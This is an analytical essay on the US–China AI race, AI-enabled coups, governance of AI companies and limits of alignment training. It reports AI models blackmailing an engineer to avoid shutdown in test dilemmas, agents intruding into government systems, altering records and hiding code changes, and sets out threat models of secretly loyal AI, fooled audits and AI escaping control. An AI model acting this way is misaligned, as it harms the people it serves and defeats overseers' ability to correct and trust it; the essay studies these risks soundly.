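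The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading because MAIM requires a country to strike first against a rival that has not attacked anyone, while under mutual assured destruction a country that doesn't attack is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the main dangers of a race, and think it is especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. MAIM is meant to discourage racing and prevent such a war, but in that situation it could cause one.

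MAIM's weaknesses make it a poor guarantee of stability, but trying for dominance would still be risky. Even a small chance of war with a nuclear power might be enough to deter the leader.

### Whether China is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing to AGI only if its main goal in decisions about frontier AI is to get there before others. Such a country would avoid rules that slowed it down and try to slow its competitors. In 2025, they did not think such a race was under way. Rendall and colleagues took the same view of China in October 2026, though many people assume that China is racing.

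Chinese policy fits this view fairly well. The government's "AI Plus" plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy rather than reaching AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of shortages and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

China's chip purchases also suggest that it may not be trying to reach AGI as soon as possible. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Since China can't make enough chips itself, a government in a hurry would probably have encouraged companies to buy as many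 as they could. Beijing may instead be planning for a longer race, in which it doesn't want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. However, Bessent was defending his government's chip policy, which looks better if China isn't buying.

Chinese laboratories sound more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told Chinese interviewers that his company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point for superintelligence. Several companies still publish the weights of very good models, which suggests they aren't seeking a decisive advantage, though Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic also believes that the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. That may be true, but China could pursue that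 lead without racing to AGI.

American behaviour is mixed too. The US government says it is in a race for dominance and restricts chip sales, but it also lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, its main competitor. By the strict definition, neither government is clearly racing, although some of their companies may be.

This could change quickly. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that whether China races will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is advancing and how hard it would be to catch up. American talk of dominance might persuade Beijing that AGI really would give the winner dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible, and each side can influence what the other does.

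### How much the leader can afford to slow down

The heads of the leading American companies now say that AI is advancing too fast, but they disagree with their critics about what they can do about it while competing with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

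He proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has committed to this.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Otherwise, he fears, Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

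Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But Bessent put the American lead over China at only three to six months in April 2026, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). If that is about right, the United States could not slow down by a year without falling behind, unless China slowed down too or the lead grew first. This helps explain why Anthropic asks for both slower development and tighter chip controls.

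In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he argues that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". A country might lead in hacking, robotics, scientific discovery or the use of AI in factories without leading in the others. Even with a better model, somebody has to mine the minerals for drones, build the factories, train the units and get the drones to the battlefield. Bauschard asks which ability would let China defeat American defences, whether China could use it on a large scale, and whether it would last beyond the next model release. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly objects that people who fear China reaching AGI first have left its advantages "unspecified".

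This criticism is fair. A better model could conceivably lead to domination in several ways, such as through hacking that disables a country's nuclear weapons, but Amodei would need to say which one he has in mind and why a lead of months would be enough.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese government. This criticism is less fair, since Amodei considers both possibilities. The weaker part of Amodei's argument is the claim that American companies are preventing the risks that Chinese ones would run, because the incident that alarmed him happened at an American company. Anthropic does have some evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of harmful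 requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But the second figure measures how easily people can misuse a model, which is weak evidence of whether it would escape control.

An overwhelming American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American companies' work if it thought they were close to AGI, before their advantage became permanent. Anthropic wants 12 to 24 months as a safety margin, but China could see that period as its last chance to act.

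Other critics attacked the proposal from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks slowing down would help Beijing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but doesn't want AI companies to control it. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

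Parrack, who writes for Forethought, thinks the United States has room to slow its research because its lead in models matters less than its lead in compute, which he puts at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed grows more slowly than compute, so the American laboratory might work about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore give up some speed to work on safety and still keep pace.

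The United States could also use its spare compute to run AI workers. Suppose it has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China spends half a unit on research and an American laboratory matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for other uses and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply a starting ratio of only 5 to 1, which would leave the United States with 9 times as much spare compute as China. That is still a large advantage, but it would shrink if export controls failed, and having more AI workers might not make up for their being much less capable than China's.

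Parrack admits that America's lead is worth little if China can steal its models. He sees this as another reason to slow down, because the laboratories are not on course to protect them from a determined government and need time to improve their security.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Amodei's third step has barely begun. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, open a channel for reporting incidents, and sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts considered the steps worthwhile.

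The US and China left the scope of their incident channel vague. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House did not say what would count as an incident, but it did say that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese government's statement called it AI throughout the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)*. The difference is partly branding, but it could affect what the channel covers. There would be no incidents to report yet if it covered only superintelligence in the usual sense, while there could be some every day if it covered all AI.

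Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

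Bessent described the agreement in two ways, first as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions", then as requiring it before any "major military operation" begins. The second version would leave out much, possibly including hacking, which a government might not regard as a major operation even though it could be one of the quickest ways to turn a lead in AI into power over a rival. A human could also be involved merely by pressing a button when the AI recommended it.

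Neither agreement limits how fast the two countries develop AI. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and after the meeting Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, had warned that talks must not "drift toward global governance".

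The talks could still prepare for a slowdown. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the talks with China to write joint guidelines and develop ways to verify that both sides follow them. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss the risk of losing control of AI and how to moderate the pace of its development, though it did not expect a treaty.

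Verification is the hardest part, because each government would have to let foreigners learn something about its most valuable data centres to show that it had slowed down. An incident channel is much easier to accept, because each side decides what to tell the other.

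## Company, government or a small group within them

The candidates so far have been countries and alliances, but particular people hold the access rights to an AI system, sign the contracts and give the orders. If the United States built AGI first, control might go to the head of an AI company, the president, the two of them together, or senior people in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The fourth premise of the case for winning, that the winner controls the system, doesn't specify which of these people would be the winner.

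### What each contender has and lacks

Company leaders decide what the model learns and which instructions it refuses, and they can use each new version before anyone outside the company has seen it. But they have no army or police, and they live under the laws of a government that could arrest them or seize their data centres.

A head of government has soldiers, spies and prosecutors but depends on companies for the AI. In a democracy, courts, legislators and voters can also limit what the leader does. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *What Will Come of Trump's Radical Remaking of the Presidency?* (2026) that these limits have weakened in the United States. He writes that the Trump administration has concentrated enormous power in the president's own office, partly through executive orders that in effect take over Congress's job of making laws. The next president will inherit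 those powers, whichever party wins.

A company and a head of government working together would have nearly everything they needed to take power, though one might end up controlling the other. In a story by the researcher Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, a fictional company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The American government, afraid of China, merges all the country's AI development into one secret project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 those advisers draft most of the proposals, assess the options and filter what the members learn. They favour Apex too subtly for outsiders to notice, so its executives don't need to stage a coup.

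The security services have secrecy, skilled hackers and access to classified systems, but people disagree about how much to worry about them. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups lists military officials among the three groups most likely to seize power, along with heads of state and the leaders of AI projects. A later Forethought estimate leaves out individual military and intelligence officers because its author considers them less likely to succeed. An officer would need the AI to obey him rather than his superiors, who would probably have had more say in how it was built.

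### Why a coup might need fewer people

People who want to seize a country have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of warning the authorities. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. It rises to 37 percent with 100 people and 90 percent with ten. Real plotters influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but they show how much a plotter would gain by replacing people with machines.

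Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help in *AI-Enabled Coups*, their April 2025 report for Forethought.

The first is AI loyal to an institution's leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their examples, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. In another, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers persuade the company that this would hurt productivity.

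The second is hidden loyalty. A company head could order the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to the one after it, and eventually the army might buy a later generation. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the company head might not need to take over openly, because the systems could ignore some orders and follow others. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

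Audits could catch a hidden loyalty. If five auditors worked independently and each had a 40 percent chance of finding it, they would all miss it only about 8 percent of the time. But if all five relied on AI tools from the company they were auditing, and the tools had the same loyalty, five audits might be no better than one.

The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves, giving security or productivity as the reason, and have millions of copies working on weapons, hacking or political strategy. They wouldn't necessarily have to defeat an army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the other units from intervening.

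Exclusive access could become dangerous earliest, since loyal and secretly loyal AI can help with a coup only after governments and armies have put it in important positions. Exclusive access also makes loyal and secretly loyal AI more likely. A president with superhuman advice would be better at getting loyal AI into the army, and a company head could use AI research that nobody else had seen to hide an AI's loyalty from outside experts.

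These dangers exist even if alignment isn't solved. If developers failed to notice that their AI had goals of its own, a plotter might use it to take over a country and then lose the country to the AI. Forethought also thinks that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country leading in superhuman AI.

One reason to doubt that a small group will use AI to seize power is that, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Armies also have good reasons to be careful about weapons that might turn on them, and if several companies keep selling equally good AI, nobody will have exclusive access. Gunitsky's objection that rulers will always depend on engineers also applies here, although it gets weaker as AI takes over the engineering.

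### A 23 percent estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that someone builds superintelligence this century and that developers solve the alignment problem in time. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. That includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back.

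Torges leaves out futures in which most people lose their influence without anyone deliberately taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

One of the two largest routes is for the leader of an autocracy to overtake the democracies. The leader already controls the military and could fairly easily take control of domestic AI, but would first have to catch up, perhaps by stealing models, sabotaging rivals or investing huge amounts of state money. Torges gives this a 2 to 10 percent chance. He thinks it is more likely if superintelligence takes a long time to arrive, because industrial capacity would then matter more, and autocracies tend to save more and have fewer regulatory barriers. The other large route is for a democratic head of government to team up with a leading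 AI company.

Of the 23 percentage points, about 15 are for routes that include a head of government, and only about 8 are for routes in which company leaders act without one. Torges's main reason for the lower figure is that the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

To get these figures, Torges gave each route a range, based partly on gut feeling and partly on a simple model. The model's inputs are gut estimates too, so it makes his opinions consistent but adds no evidence. He then added up the midpoints of the ranges, which makes sense because only one group can end up in control. But the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in the 1990s that people usually give an event a higher total probability when they judge it piece by piece, so the long list of routes may have raised the total.

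The figure also depends heavily on Torges's assumption that there is a 70 percent chance a country could turn its AI into a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. He doesn't defend this number in the post and says he is fairly uncertain about it. Dividing 23 by 0.7 shows that he gives roughly a one in three chance that a small group will control whichever country leads. The table shows how his total changes if the 70 percent changes and the one-third stays the same.

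| Chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage | Chance that fewer than 25 people control the future |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 70% (Torges) | 23% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 3% |

These are approximations, because one of his routes, a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, doesn't depend on the 70 percent. One of the lower rows is a better fit for someone who expects leads in AI to stay short, or nuclear weapons to keep deterring attacks.

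The total would also be lower with a stricter definition of a small group, such as fewer than five people. Less likely routes that Torges doesn't describe might raise it to around 25 percent. His 23 percent is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and alignment being solved. If the first had an 80 percent chance of happening and the second then had a 50 percent chance, the overall probability would be about 9 percent.

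### Washington and the companies in 2026

Torges's low figure for companies rests on the claims that a government can see a company becoming too powerful and can stop it. Several disputes in 2026 give some evidence about both claims.

The best-known dispute began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its systems. Anthropic sued. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a designation made under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as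 The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Each side feared a danger that Forethought had described the year before. Anthropic didn't want the executive to have AI that would carry out any order. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, which is close to a worry about hidden loyalties, and the appeals court's majority agreed. To address these dangers, Forethought had proposed contracts that would give both sides bargaining power, including a veto over particularly dangerous uses. The Pentagon turned down a contract of roughly that kind, and if the ruling stands, other companies may hesitate to ask for one.

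*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. By that definition, neither side had much power over the other in this dispute. The Pentagon did not get Claude without restrictions, and Anthropic could not stop it from looking for another supplier. The designation did not ruin Anthropic, which raised nearly $94 billion on the stock market in November, according to Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 27* (2026).

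Other parts of the government have had more success. The export-control order behind the shutdown of Anthropic's best models in June is strong evidence that Washington can stop a company when it wants to. The president also has influence that no statute gives him. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that when the stock market fell sharply in November, Trump intervened to get Jensen Huang reinstated as the head of Nvidia. A president who can do that for a chief executive could presumably ask for something in return, and a partnership between a head of government and a company might begin this way.

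Governments have been much worse at seeing what companies' AI is doing. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) collects several cases from the year. OpenAI didn't notice when its agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI wasn't trying to seize power in any of these cases, and a company that was would work harder to avoid detection.

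The US government also learned from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems that protect data. In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). In their reply, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

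The NSA had a sensible reason for its request, since criminals and foreign spies could use the findings. But its plan would also have given one intelligence agency and a few employees exclusive access to a powerful way of breaking codes. Forethought recommends giving such capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, while several independent groups monitor their use. Whether the NSA's plan would have been safe depends on who else, such as a congressional committee, would have known what the team was doing.

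The government asked for even less in the White House accord of 29 September. Görgen describes the document, which Trump also signed, as a "morally binding" commitment that encourages companies to put controls on model training, set up teams to prevent unintended intrusions and hire outside auditors. The auditors report to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but didn't say what they would be.

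Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, which would, among other things, decide how companies report incidents. According to Görgen, Altman told his employees that the labs would have to create it without the government.

The evidence from 2026 supports half of Torges's reason for giving companies a low probability. The US government can stop a company, at least for now, but it often learns what the company's AI has done only when somebody tells it. Its ability to stop a company also depends on having other suppliers. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, so the government can punish one and buy from another. She expects armies to depend wholly on AI for defence against other countries' AI. If one company were then far ahead,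 switching off its AI could leave the country defenceless, and the company's head could refuse demands that no company could refuse today.

### Who controls the companies

If a company did keep control of its AI, it would matter who controls the company. Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, but people who buy them get almost no say (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

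- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board.
- A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

The founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing voting control. That control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Three people could therefore keep a majority of the votes with a small part of the company's value. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

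This structure gives the trust and the founders some power to check each other. The trust could in principle replace the chief executive through the directors it elects, and the founders can block most other decisions. The structure also protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to cut back on safety to make more money. But nobody outside the company can easily overrule the founders and the trust if the two agree. The founders, trustees and directors together probably number fewer than 25 people, which would make them a small group by Torges's definition.

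OpenAI relies instead on a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26 percent of it and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Microsoft had about 27 percent, and employees and other investors had the rest. Formally, this gives OpenAI's founders much less power than Anthropic's have. But almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

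OpenAI also shows that a board's formal powers can mean little in practice. In November 2023, the board of the charity that controlled it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The employees could overrule the board because OpenAI was worth very little without them. If AI did their work, the same threat would achieve nothing. The outcome might then depend on whose instructions the AI followed, so the rules for instructing it could matter more than the rules for electing directors.

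The accord's auditing plan looks weaker given who controls the companies' boards. An outside auditor who found something alarming at Anthropic would report to a board that the trust mostly chose. At Meta, the auditor would report to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace, because he controls most of the votes.

### Proposed checks

Company heads say they want checks on their own power. Altman has voiced fears that too few people could end up controlling AI (Wheatley 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that companies have taken on some state powers before, as the East India Company did, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with AI on their own. Both men run companies in the race, and Amodei's essay also calls for tighter chip controls on China, which would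 help Anthropic.

One proposal is to give several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A congressional committee with AI as good as the president's could work out what a secret programme was for, find a loophole in an executive order before it took effect, or test whether a military system would obey an illegal command. Forethought wants developers to tell legislators from all the major parties what their systems can do, including those used only internally. Sharing access and information in this way might work better when different parties control different branches. Democrats won Congress in the November midterms, so from January they will have a strong motive to monitor a Republican president.

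Congress would need a right to use these systems that neither the president nor the supplier could suspend. Otherwise, another order like the one in June could cut Congress off along with everyone else. Congress would also need models from more than one company, because giving the White House, Congress and the courts access wouldn't help if they all used the same secretly loyal AI.

Hadshar doubts that old checks will be enough, even if everybody respects them. Qureshi, who interviewed her, reports that she is unsure whether institutions that evolved over centuries to work at human speed will keep up with AI. An eight-month court case, for example, would do little to stop a plan carried out in eight days. Judges and legislators could use AI to speed up some of their work, but they would still need time to hear both sides and vote.

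Sharing AI more widely increases the risk of theft, because a spy could steal it from any of its users. Forethought therefore proposes different rules for different abilities. Several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons, but few people would use it. Employees and auditors would get access to AI that does AI research, so that they could look for hidden loyalties. Developers would share AI that is good at political strategy as widely as they safely could, in some cases with foreign governments. This last proposal would give away part of the lead, which conflicts with the aim of winning the race.

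Other proposals would make the AI itself harder to misuse. Forethought wants companies to split the development of each model among different teams, have several people review all the code, and take a digital fingerprint of the finished model so anyone can tell if someone has altered it. These rules would have to bind the chief executive, who is most able to get around them. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

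Amodei suggests that a court or a legal review panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that Congress should ban their use inside the United States. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. The off switch seems more useful than the ban, which would be easy to ignore. With the switch, the weapons would stop working even if soldiers defied the court, as long as nobody had tampered with it.

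Forethought also advises against merging all American AI development into a single project unless other dangers make it necessary. The Manhattan Project-style programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed might cause such a merger, depending on how Congress designed it. A single project would be easier to protect from foreign spies, and it would end the race between American companies. But it would leave no rival with the skill to examine its models, and the army would have only one supplier. The people who most want the United States to win may therefore be asking for the arrangement that would make it easiest for a few Americans to take control of AGI for themselves.

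All these checks have to be in place before AI can help much with a coup, because a leader who already had such AI could remove them. Forethought argues that even very powerful people should support the checks now, since none of them knows who will win and most would lose. This argument is most persuasive while several companies are within months of one another. A president or chief executive who was confident of winning would have much less reason to accept it.

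## Whether the winner's values would steer the system

The fifth premise of the case for winning is that the controller's values steer the system and keep steering it. People who want a democracy to win often say more simply that if one does, democratic values will shape the future. Five things must happen for that to come true.

1. The democracy wins.
2. People who answer to its citizens control the system.
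3. Those people try to give it the public's values.
4. The system adopts those values.
5. The values last.

If the democracy has already won and each of the four remaining steps has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all four happen is 24 percent (0.7^4). That chance would be 66 percent if each step were 90 percent likely, and 6 percent if each were 50 percent likely.

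The remaining 76 percent would not all be tyranny, because the system might adopt most of what the public values, or an unaccountable controller might turn out to be kind.

If an autocrat wins, fewer things have to go right for his values to steer the system. A ruler who wants AI to serve him doesn't have to answer to anyone or care what the public values. The system only has to adopt his values and keep them, which at the same odds would happen 49 percent of the time. With these made-up numbers, a ruler's values would be twice as likely to steer the system after an autocratic victory as citizens' values would be after a democratic one. That is a good reason to fear an autocratic victory, and also a reason to expect less from a democratic one.

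Accountable control is less likely because a few people might take over, and public values would be harder to sustain if elections and courts lost their force. Getting the system to adopt any chosen values is a technical problem.

### If alignment fails, nobody's values win

A state with a decisive advantage could become the world's first single ruler. But Rendall and colleagues point out that if a superintelligence escaped human control, it might rule instead. It would then make no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built it.

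This could happen without anyone programming the AI to be hostile. Reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training AI, rewards a system for what it does, regardless of why. An AI that is honest because it values honesty would earn the same rewards as one that is honest because it expects to be checked, but the second would behave differently once it was sure nobody was checking. Rendall and colleagues add that the best models can often tell when somebody is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour.

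Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out the right values for itself. Philosophers dispute this, and even a system that knew what was right might not act on it. If the hope were justified, contestants would lose their reason to race, since all their superintelligences would arrive at the same values.

The most detailed recent evidence on whether training can give a model particular values comes from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe it can align its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how older Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to company email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

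The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they used responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. It fell to about 1 percent with a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a broader audit, so the improvement seems to have carried over to situations unlike the training.

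Another experiment used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents didn't cover this kind of blackmail scenario.

Other results are less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, answered differently when researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believed. It had apparently learned to describe a character without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

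OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that mostly failed. Researchers trained some versions of a model on documents about well-behaved AI and others on documents about badly behaved AI, but the versions scored about the same on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but a method that works at one laboratory may not work at another.

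Automated research might speed up this work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude looked for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour and improved the benchmark scores for all ten. However, the blackmail experiments had already shown that a model can do well on a test without becoming much safer elsewhere.

New failures have also kept appearing. In later Anthropic research, agents in simulated workplaces altered records, hid changes to code and mislabelled transcripts. Claude models also got into real computer systems or took unauthorised actions on the internet during security tests that Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute reported in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models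 and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had refocused on problems like these. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Failures of this training are also getting harder to notice. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning will miss more.

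Developers can clearly influence a model's values, but they are much less able to ensure that those values hold in unfamiliar situations. A superintelligence that had just won control of the world would be in a very unfamiliar situation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models were pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

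Racing could make this worse. If a country cuts safety work, its chance of winning might rise from 60 to 70 percent while the chance that its system adopts the intended values falls from 70 to 60 percent. Its chance of winning with a system that has those values would still be 42 percent, but a disaster would be more likely for everyone else.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of that lead to work on alignment at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the US government would want to do this. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

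### Obedience, written values or many masters

Even if alignment works, someone has to decide whose intentions the system should follow. Developers could build a system that obeys whoever controls it, train it on a written statement of values, or make it answer to several parties.

| Design | Whose values enter | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys its controller | The controller's, plus the developer's wherever instructions leave gaps | The controller, at any time, or anyone who seizes the controls |
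| Trained on a written statement | Those of the people who write it, as the training interprets them | The developer, by rewriting the statement and retraining |
| Answers to many parties | A compromise among everyone with a vote or a veto | Whatever majority the rules require |

If a democracy built an obedient system, the system would follow the values of whoever held office, which might differ from the public's. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and the Pentagon's refusal to accept limits on its use of Claude fits that expectation. But obedience lets people correct their mistakes. If voters replace the leader, the system serves the new one, provided the old one hands over the controls.

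A written statement is harder for a leader to override on a whim, and if the developer publishes it, citizens can read it and object. But the text alone doesn't determine what the system will value. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before showing them examples of good behaviour. Two models that saw identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents.

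The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a model to like cream cheese and dislike Brie de Meaux. Before this training, one copy had read documents that attributed such preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. Afterward, the first took pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible art and fashion. An auditor who saw only the cheese examples would have thought both copies were getting the same training.

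AI also helps interpret the statement. In the experiments with difficult advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the responses they trained the model on, and then rewrite them to fit the constitution. When they left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Claude's reading of the constitution therefore had a large effect on the new model. If developers repeat this over many generations of models, small misreadings could add up.

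A system that answers to many parties reduces the danger from any one of them. If 10 percent of the people who might control a superintelligence would use it terribly, the risk with a single controller is 10 percent. On a council of nine that decides by majority, at least five members would have to be that bad, and the chance of this is less than 0.1 percent if members are chosen independently. In practice they might not be, because a president or a chief executive might choose all nine.

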